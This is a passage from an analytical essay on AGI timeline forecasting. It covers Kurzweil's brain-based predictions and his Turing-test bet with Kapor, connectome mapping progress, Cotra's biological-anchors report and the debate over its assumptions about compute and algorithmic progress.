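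Allen and Greaves wrote mostly about understanding the brain. Kurzweil had assumed that brain science would speed up as its tools did, but they described a "complexity brake" that slows it down. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", since closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. If so, a scanner twice as good may leave researchers with more new questions than it helps them answer.

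Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. A photocopier can copy a page of Finnish for someone who reads no Finnish. But Allen and Greaves had already pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts behave when they move. A photocopier only has to reproduce the ink on the page, but nobody knows which features of a neuron a scanner may leave out.

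Within days, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil's main argument was that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is small.

The human genome takes up about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive and can be compressed. Kurzweil put the compressed size at 23 million bytes in 2001 (*One Half an Argument*, Edge), at 30 to 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, and at 50 million in 2010, according to Science 2.0. Fifty million bytes is 4 × 10^8 bits, and he thought about half of this described the brain. He estimated that recording all the connections in an adult brain would take 10^18 bits, billions of times more. The brain's design can take up so much less space than its connections because the design is repetitive. For example,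 the genes specify the basic wiring pattern of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats it billions of times. Experience supplies most of the remaining information.

The numbers are hard to dispute. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the design would still be tiny compared with the brain. The weak step is the inference that a small design is easy to discover. The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2010 that genes specify proteins, rather than describing a brain as a blueprint describes a house. The proteins fold and interact in cells that divide, move and signal to each other, and this process produces the brain. Reading the genome without simulating the process, he argued, would reveal very little. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and had used the genome's size only to limit how complex the design could be.

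That reply is correct, but it concedes most of what Kurzweil needed to rebut Allen. Knowing the maximum length of a design doesn't let us estimate how many years people will need to find it. Turing had made this point about a much shorter program when he defied anyone to predict its answers from its earlier ones. Kurzweil's argument does count against a strong version of the complexity brake, in which every circuit in the brain is different and scientists must study each one separately.

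### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, published the rules. They are much stricter than those of any Turing test described so far:

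- Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, one computer and three people whom the judges do not know.
- Each interview lasts two hours, so there are 24 hours of conversation in a trial. A session consists of at least three trials.
- Any candidate may invent a life history.
- Each judge says whether each candidate is a person or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
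- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking is the harder part. Even a computer that imitated a human perfectly, so that the judges ranked the candidates at random, could fail nearly half of the trials by chance. The rules do not specify how many trials in a session it must pass. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, would have to decide that.

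Kapor argued that a judge may ask about anything in human experience, and that people learn most of what they know by living and add to it from books. He did not believe that a machine could learn enough by reading. His doubt was reasonable in 2002, and he was right to focus on whether reading is enough. Language models have since learned far more by reading than he expected, and interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments usually could not identify them in five minutes. A two-hour test with a judge who knows what to look for is harder, because the machine has to remain consistent throughout and the judge can try to teach it something.

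The bet was still open in October 2026, and Kurzweil has not tried to win it on weak evidence. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that he rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test in 2014 and posted a transcript of his own conversation with the program. He expected a long period of similarly dubious claims. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus whether Kurzweil would win, and in October 2025 they gave him an 85% chance.

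### Worms, flies and mice

Kurzweil expected engineers to have working models of the whole human brain by about 2025. The best measure of progress in brain science is the connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Researchers make one by cutting tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing each slice with an electron microscope, and tracing every neuron from one picture to the next.

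| Tissue | Year | Cells mapped | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 neurons | About 7,000 |
| Brain of a fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 neurons | 548,000 |
| Brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | Over 50 million |
| A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | Over 200,000 cells, not all neurons | About 500 million |
| Human brain | – | 86 billion neurons (not mapped) | Roughly 10^14 |

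The largest complete map of a brain or nervous system grew from 302 neurons to 139,255 in 38 years, which is one doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, researchers would need another

4.3 × log₂(86,000,000,000 ÷ 139,255) ≈ 83 years

to map a human brain, and would finish in about 2107. Two points make a poor trend, and nearly all the growth came after 2020, so the true date could be much earlier. If the number doubled every year, as Kurzweil claimed for scanning resolution, it would be 2043. Even that is 14 years after he expected the finished software.

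The worm also shows that a map of the wiring is not enough to make a working model. John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published its connectome in 1986, after more than a decade of tracing by hand. Forty years later, nobody can run the map on a computer and get the full behaviour of a worm. The microscope pictures show which neurons touch, but not how strong each connection is, and often not whether one neuron excites or quiets the other. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. In 2023 a group at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, recorded how the others responded in more than 20,000 pairs, and found that the wiring predicted the responses poorly. Allen and Greaves had used the example of a bird to describe the same problem.

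There has been progress, though. In 2024 researchers in Beijing simulated 136 of the worm's neurons in a virtual body, which wriggled towards food in a lifelike zigzag. The map did not include the strengths of the connections, so the researchers had to adjust them until the activity looked right.

Researchers got surprisingly far in modelling the fruit fly's brain with very little detail. Philip Shiu and his colleagues gave every neuron in the adult brain the same simple rule, which is to add up its inputs, fire when the total reaches a threshold, and start again. They took the connections from the map and used a program's predictions of which ones excite and which inhibit. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the model activated the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as happens in a real fly. In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind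 to a simulated body and released a video of it walking, grooming and feeding. The map covers only the brain and leaves out the nerve cord that largely controls a fly's legs, so Eon's engineers used ready-made programs to move the limbs. The simulated brain chose between only a few actions and does not learn, so it is a long way from a complete copy of a fly's.

The mouse data of 2025 are valuable because they let researchers compare what a neuron does with how it is connected. Before cutting up the tissue, researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. But the tissue was only a cubic millimetre, about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain. When the institute Allen founded and its Japanese partners simulated an entire mouse cortex of about nine million neurons later that year, they had to fill in most of the wiring from averages.

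The largest attempt to do what Kurzweil had in mind was Europe's Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose the project for up to a billion euros of funding. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its narrow aims and its management, and Markram's leadership ended the following year. The project closed in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared databases, computers with brain-like chips, and some medical research, but no simulation of a human brain. One of the most detailed results from Markram's own group, published in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons.

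Kurzweil's premise about brain science was therefore wrong by decades, whereas his timetable for computers slipped by perhaps a few years. AI has also so far contributed more to mapping connectomes than it has gained from them, the reverse of what he expected. Neural networks traced most of the adult fly's neurons in microscope images, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting the mistakes.

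### What AI took from the study of minds

AI did take several ideas from neuroscience and psychology, most of them long before anyone had a connectome.

The artificial neuron goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a machine that learned by changing the strengths of connections between such units. David Rumelhart, another psychologist, was one of three people who made backpropagation well known in 1986.

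The design of image networks is based partly on experiments on cats. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found around 1960 that some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge at one place and angle, and others to the same edge anywhere in a small area. The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a program in 1980, and LeCun's network for reading digits used a similar one.

Learning from rewards came from psychologists' work on conditioning in animals. An influential theory of 1972 held that an animal learns only when it is surprised, in proportion to the difference between what it expected and what it got. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended this to sequences of events. In their method, the program keeps an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each situation, and after every step it computes an error:

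error = reward received + γ × V(new situation) − V(old situation)

The number γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make distant rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and a program estimates its chance of winning a game of backgammon at 40%. After its next move, the estimate is 60%. The move itself earns no reward, so the error is 0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the program raises its estimate of the earlier position without waiting for the end of the game. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and two colleagues reported that certain neurons in monkeys' brains, which release dopamine, behave much as if they were signalling this error, so an engineering idea that began in psychology went on to explain something about the brain.

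These are hints about how to build a machine that learns, not theories of how people think. Engineers dropped whatever did not help, and real neurons probably do not use backpropagation, at least not in the form that works on computers.

### Progress without a theory of thought

Language models needed even less from the study of minds. As a model learns to predict the next word, it gives every possible word a probability, and its error on the word that actually follows is

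error = −log₂(probability the model gave to that word).

If the text reads "The horse drank some water" and the model gave "water" a probability of one half, the error is 1 bit. If it gave one eighth, the error is 3 bits. Backpropagation then reduces this error.

Doing this doesn't require anyone to define understanding, decide which facts matter, or describe how a person would reach the answer. The text supplies both the question and the correct answer, trillions of times over. Developers can compare two designs by training both and seeing which has the lower error, without having to explain why it did better. The design behind current models came out of research on translation, and although its central component is called "attention", its inventors did not derive it from psychologists' theories of attention.

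This was possible because people had already done the thinking and written much of it down. Cannon's principle that one can copy a system without understanding it turned out to be right, but the thing copied was people's writing rather than the brain.

Kurzweil deserves some credit here. His speech recognition programs learned from thousands of hours of recordings, and he expected intelligent machines to learn for themselves and to master all the knowledge on the internet. In a July 2006 talk arguing that AI would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years, he pointed to the huge databases that had recently appeared on the web, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. But he expected the learning methods to come from detailed models of the brain. If he wins his bet, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong that a lack of brain science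 was holding machines back.

### Learning that continues

Some researchers think the progress of language models will stop short of AGI because it lacks a theory. Wang and colleagues argued in 2014 that AI and cognitive science, the study of the mind, started with the same goal and both abandoned it. AI researchers turned to solving particular problems, and cognitive scientists to describing people in ever greater detail. Neither asked what any intelligent system, human or computer, must do and why. Knowing that people forget a telephone number after half a minute is of little help in building AGI. It would help much more to know whether every system with limited memory has to forget, and what it should forget first.

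Their main example of what is missing is continuous learning, in which people build on everything they have learned before. Ordinary machine learning "can never lead to" this, they wrote, because the program follows a fixed, repeatable procedure that ignores its own history. They wanted systems that assemble small steps as they go, depending on their experience and the situation.

This claim goes too far as a statement of principle, though it has held up well as a description of a practical difficulty. A fixed procedure can behave differently every time if it keeps a record of what has happened to it, and they conceded that each small step follows a predetermined rule. A language model's answer already depends on everything earlier in the conversation.

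In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found one form of the difficulty when they trained a small network on sums that add one to a number, then on sums that add two. The network quickly forgot the ones as it learned the twos, because both used the same connections. Children do not forget earlier sums in this way. Developers avoid the problem by mixing all the training material together and freezing the connections before they release a model. The model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, and it can keep written notes, but its connections do not change. A new employee, by contrast, is usually much better at the job after six months, and could not say exactly what has changed.

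People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a hundred thousand times as much. The comparison is partly unfair, because the child can also see and touch things and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and the model learns about far more subjects. The gap still suggests that people use a better method of learning than backpropagation on text.

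This does not mean engineers need a theory of that method. There is evidence on both sides. In 1995 James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the brain avoids McCloskey and Cohen's problem by having two systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. Google DeepMind later used similar replay in a program that learned to play Atari video games, and cited the brain as a precedent. But an engineer who has never heard of the hippocampus might well think of mixing old examples with new ones, and a version of the method was in use for robots by the early 1990s.

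The record since 2012 favours the engineers, because machines learned to recognise objects and understand ambiguous sentences without the theory of the mind that these abilities had also seemed to require. But millions of examples of those skills already existed. Hardly anyone has kept a daily record of what a person learns over ten years in one job and does differently as a result. If developers can generate such experience, or if a model's notes can substitute well enough for changing its connections, continual learning may come the way conversation did. If not, somebody may have to find out how people do it, and brain science has produced a few good ideas about that question but no estimate of when it will be answered.

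## Forecasting from the computation in brains and evolution, 2020 to 2026

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when AGI would arrive mainly from the computing power needed to run a mind, not the much larger amount needed to create one by training. Around 2020, researchers at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser had studied old forecasts, tried to estimate when someone could afford that training.

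### The brain's speed

Forecasters still needed an estimate of how much computation the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations a second would be enough for a computer with the right program to do any task as well as a brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the number.

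One method is to count signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Another method takes the computing power an existing program uses to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec had done with the retina. A third uses a physical limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The last method estimates how much information brain cells can send each other, because a computer that matched the brain might need comparable links between its parts.

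Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough for a computer with the right program to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that it would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He also warned that the right program might be very hard to create.

### Six estimates of training compute

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain's speed to estimate how much computation it would take to create the program. In September 2020 she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on an online forum and asked readers not to share it widely, because many of the numbers were still changing. It still became one of the most influential forecasts of the early 2020s. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises its method and figures.

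Cotra forecast transformative AI, which she defined as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She took this to mean that the world economy would grow by 20% to 30% a year, instead of 2% to 3%, if people used the software wherever it was profitable. A machine could be an AGI without meeting this definition, for example if it cost too much to run.

Cotra's report treats the brain as proof that a certain amount of computing is enough to produce general intelligence. But it is not obvious what counts as training a brain, so she considered six possibilities, which she called biological anchors.

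The lifetime anchor counts only the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. By 2020, OpenAI had already used about a third of that to train its language model GPT-3. Cotra raised the estimate to about 10^28 FLOP, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and partly because a lower figure would imply that existing training runs had a good chance of producing transformative AI.

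The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny roundworm. Her total was 10^41 FLOP, which over roughly a billion years (3 × 10^16 seconds) is only about 3,000 operations a second for each animal.

Three more anchors start from an artificial neural network that does about as much computing as a brain for each "subjective second", the time in which a person would take in the same amount of data. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. The training compute is then

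operations per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example.

The last term is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. A change to a program that predicts the next word can be judged almost immediately, while a change to one that learns to run a company might take a year to judge. If a network performs 10^16 operations per subjective second and needs 10^14 examples, training takes 10^30 FLOP when each example lasts one second, about 10^35 when each lasts a day, and about 3 × 10^37 when each lasts a year. Cotra considered this term the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

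The genome anchor also assumes a network that computes as fast as a brain, but with only as many adjustable parameters as there are bytes in the human genome. Its training needs a long horizon because it resembles evolution, in which a change to the genes may take a whole generation to prove useful.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
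| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to about 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six figures were much too low.

### The forecast and its revision

These figures are for training with the methods of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra made three further assumptions:

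- **Algorithms:** the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.
- **Price:** the cost of a given amount of computing would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold.
- **Spending:** the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

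She calculated a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an analysis of these forecasts, her most aggressive assumptions gave a median of 2040 and her most conservative 2090.

Her diagnosis premise was that training compute was the main thing lacking. She had better evidence for it than Moravec had in 1976, because several old methods had started working once researchers gave them more compute, and language models improved predictably with it. She did not fully accept the nothing-else premise. She thought her model made arrival by early dates look too likely, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could cause delays. She also thought it made arrival by late dates look too unlikely, because researchers would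 probably have found other routes by then.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, whereas in 2020 she had put it at about 15% by 2036. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative AI, thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

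### A worked example

The wait until someone can train a model that meets an anchor follows from the same formula as for hardware, written with yearly growth instead of a doubling time:

log(compute required ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth).

Start with GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34, or 100 billion times as much. Spending that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. If the price of computing and the compute needed both halve every two and a half years, each contributes a factor of 1.32. Together they give

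1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.46

times as much effective compute each year. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. At this rate a 100-billionfold increase takes about 28 years, so the date is 2048.

*Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) used growth rates that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had since measured. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. At that rate, the same increase takes about ten years, which gives 2030.

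| Anchor | Year reached at 2.46 times a year | Year reached at 12 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2032 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2042 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2048 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2036 |

The later dates are too early because the table leaves out Cotra's limits. If the US economy grew tenfold by 2100 and a developer spent 1% of US GDP on one training run, that would buy only about 10^35 FLOP, even if computing were a million times cheaper than in 2020. Better algorithms would have to provide the remaining factor of a million needed to reach the evolution anchor. The faster rate may not last even until 2030.

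As in earlier forecasts from hardware, a large error in the compute required moves the date only modestly. An error of a factor of 1,000 shifts it by almost eight years at the slower growth rate and by less than three at the faster one. An error in the growth rate matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally.

### The trick that never works

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about AI for two decades, published an essay against the report. He called its method "the trick that never works".

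His central objection was that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is little help in estimating how much the other needs. He compared the method to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Early aircraft also consumed energy at a different rate from birds.

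Yudkowsky's comparison with power is a fair warning against treating 10^15 FLOP/s as a threshold at which something must happen. But training neural networks with more compute has repeatedly made them more capable, whereas supplying more watts to a program does not. Cotra therefore had a reason to measure progress in compute rather than power. She still based her estimate of how much compute would be enough mainly on the brain's figure, and Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to that estimate.

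He also pointed out that people had been making such estimates since Moravec, who left out training altogether, and AGI had not followed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, paraphrases him as expecting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. This record is a good reason to suspect that Cotra's estimate also left out something important. But the predicted wait has not always been 30 years. Moravec's boldest forecast of 1976 was for only ten years ahead, and his 1998 forecast was for up to about 30.

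Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date for AGI was too late. If the methods of 2020 would not produce AGI until the 2050s, he expected researchers to find better ones before then.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered within weeks in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique attacked assumptions Cotra had not made. She had not claimed that developers would get to transformative AI by training one giant model with existing methods. That route is unusually wasteful, so the year it becomes affordable is closer to a latest date than a best guess. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting limits.

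Karnofsky's reply defends the method better than it defends Cotra's use of it. If the model gives something like a latest date, a best guess should be earlier, but Cotra wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been roughly close to her overall view in 2020. The reply therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that 2050 was too late for a median.

Alexander returned to the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then no new method had replaced the training of large neural networks, and he thought progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra had assumed. But he also thought Yudkowsky had argued soundly that AGI would come before 2050, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra expected or because somebody would find better ones. Alexander thought existing methods were working sooner.

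### Compute and spending up to 2025

Cotra's forecast of the amount of computing was very good for the first five years. GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train, by outside estimates, so a dollar bought about 6 × 10^16 FLOP. With two halvings of the price by 2025, her billion-dollar run would have used

6 × 10^16 × 4 × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The forecast was therefore accurate to within a factor of about two, which is impressive given that training compute had grown several hundredfold.

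She expected the cost to rise slightly faster than it did. Crox cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, released the same month as Grok-3. Other forecasters did much worse. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions) expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030.

A single training run is also a small part of what developers spend. Crox reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, so the GPT-4.5 run accounted for roughly 5% of a year's budget. The rest went on experiments, other models, and running models for customers. A company that can afford one run may therefore be unable to afford to develop and operate the system, and Cotra's model included only the cost of the run.

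She expected spending growth to slow after 2025 to one doubling every two years, or a factor of 1.41 a year. That looks too low, since Crox put recent growth at a factor of about 2.5 a year.

### How fast algorithms improved

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained image networks until each matched the Toronto network of 2012, and found that by 2019 matching it took 44 times less compute, a halving about every 16 months.

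She lengthened this to two to three years for two reasons. The study measured a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers had been trying to improve, whereas nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train transformative AI, because nobody had trained such a system. Reducing it might also require progress on several separate problems at once.

Her caution was reasonable, but later measurements showed faster progress. A halving every 16 months is a 1.68-fold improvement per year, which she lowered to about 1.32. In 2024, researchers at Epoch and MIT estimated from a large collection of language models that the compute needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement per year. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment explains about 30% of the gap between 1.32 and 3, and the use of image networks as evidence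 explains the rest.

Alexander attributes this to the difficulty of the task. By 2019, sorting photographs as well as the 2012 network was easy, and researchers had already found most of the large savings. They had much more to gain on language models at the limit of what anyone could train.

The figure of three times a year is uncertain. The 2024 study put the halving time between five and 14 months, which corresponds to a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. In 2025 a group at MIT tried to find where the gains had come from. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. The inventions the group tested on small models accounted for less than a hundredfold improvement, even with estimates added for those it had not tested. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older type of language network with the transformer, introduced in 2017, whose advantage grows with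 the amount of compute.

If they are right, a forecaster can't simply multiply the trends in compute and algorithms, because the two are not independent. Part of the apparent progress in algorithms happens only because developers train larger models, and it would slow down if they stopped. The 12-fold growth rate describes the recent past reasonably well but is a less reliable guide to years in which compute grows more slowly.

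Another discovery affected how much compute a brain-sized model would need. Cotra had assumed, from a 2020 study, that the number of training examples should grow as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. In 2022 a DeepMind study concluded that it should grow in proportion to N. A model 1,000 times larger then needs 1,000 times as many examples, instead of about 250 times, so training it takes four times as much compute. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that brains may be larger than they would need to be with unlimited data, because people can't easily double their experience without living twice as long. A smaller network trained on more data might therefore match them. Both effects are small compared with the error about algorithms.

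### Which input was furthest off

The worked example can separate the errors if it starts from Cotra's billion-dollar run of 2025 instead of GPT-3. The table shows when someone could train a model that meets the medium-horizon anchor.

| Assumptions corrected | Year reached |
|---|---|
| None | 2044 |
| Only compute after 2025, to 4 times a year | 2035 |
| Only algorithms since 2020, to 3 times a year | 2033 |
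| Both | 2030 |

Cotra's larger error was to underestimate algorithmic progress, which accounts for nearly all of the error up to 2025. By then algorithms had improved about 240-fold (3^5), while Cotra's rate implies a fourfold gain. The error about compute depends on growth that has only partly happened.

Alexander agrees and says that correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to the dates people now discuss. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed this weakness early on but mentioned it only in passing. His main complaint was that the whole model amounted to assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety group Apollo Research, also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for the rates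 of price and algorithmic progress, which made her results look more certain than they were. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

Crox's results suggest that Alexander's explanation is incomplete. Crox was updating a model that Tom Davidson had published through Open Philanthropy in 2023 as a successor to Cotra's. Davidson measured progress by the share of tasks that AI could do and accounted for AI speeding up its own development. He estimated that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do 20% of them. His model originally predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040.

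Updating the growth rates moved that date only to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. After allowing for some slowing of growth as costs rise, Crox arrived at about 2030.

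In this model, the lower estimate of what AGI requires mattered at least as much as faster growth, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Crox conceded that the 2.5% was hard to support with data, and tried values from 1% to 10%.

### Whether the anchors meant anything

Three days after Alexander's article, a critic replied in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) that the anchors themselves were the problem. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a small factor. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the typical error is

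2^√5 ≈ 4.7,

which is tolerable for many purposes. But if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer, multiplying it by good ones does not help.

The critic's example was the evolution anchor. Most of the computation it counts is done by nematodes, and the amount they compute has no obvious connection with how humans evolved. Other critics have tried to repair the anchor, and *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists their suggestions. Evolution also needed an environment, and simulating the whole Earth would take between 10^45 and 10^60 FLOP. We could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so evolution on Earth may have been unusually lucky, and a typical attempt might need up to a million times more computation. Hobbhahn, by contrast, wanted to cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolution searches so inefficiently. Such large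 corrections in both directions suggest that the original figure was not very informative.

Alexander answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing everything except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the median. The critic compared this to an economist who expects 2.5% growth but allows a 10% chance that Christ returns and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with advanced technology. The economist's median might be fine, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

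The critic is right that canceling errors don't make an average of bad estimates good. But the median of Cotra's forecast, 2050, depended mostly on the neural-network anchors, which had 65% of the weight, so the critic's point about worms counts more against the tails of her distribution than against the median.

The largest training runs of 2025 provide a rough test of the lifetime anchor. If algorithms improved threefold a year, those runs were equivalent to more than 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2020, which is above the anchor's median. They did not produce transformative AI, which counts against the anchor, though Cotra had given it a weight of only 5%. If algorithms instead improved at the slowest rate in the 2024 study, a run of 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to only about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is below the median, and the anchor has not yet been tested.

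Alexander also thinks recent models rule out the shortest horizon, because they already do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. This confuses task length with Cotra's horizon, which is how long a network must run in training before it is clear whether a change helped. Language models got feedback after every word in most of their training, and can now do work that takes a programmer hours. That is evidence that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra thought in 2020, although developers have since added training in which feedback comes only at the end of a longer task.

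The critic's other complaint was that Cotra's model did not account for the main advance since 2024, letting models compute for longer before answering. He counted this as the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had predicted. A reader replied that this advance gave about two years of progress almost free, but that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace growth in training. Yudkowsky's prediction was also vague enough that many inventions would fit it.

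Transformative AI had not arrived by 2026, so both sides were judging Cotra's date against newer forecasts. The critic declared that Cotra had been wrong and Yudkowsky right, but a median of 2050 cannot be proved wrong for many years. Yudkowsky gave no date in his essay, though in 2017 he had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Anyone can already check Cotra's inputs, except for the compute required for transformative AI, which no one has yet measured directly.

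Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had commented on the 2020 draft that it was the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He compared its structure to a climate model, in which users can change an assumption and recalculate, but he thought the compute required was probably much lower than Cotra's figures. According to the critic, Kokotajlo later kept the method but replaced the anchors with his own estimates.

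## Forecasts from the growth of language models, 2024 to 2026

Cotra had used brains and evolution to estimate how much computing AGI would need. By 2024 language models were good enough that some forecasters extrapolated from them instead of from biology. They looked at how much the models had improved with each increase in computing, and asked when the next increases would come.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

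Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This was what he meant by AGI, though he thought robotics might take longer.

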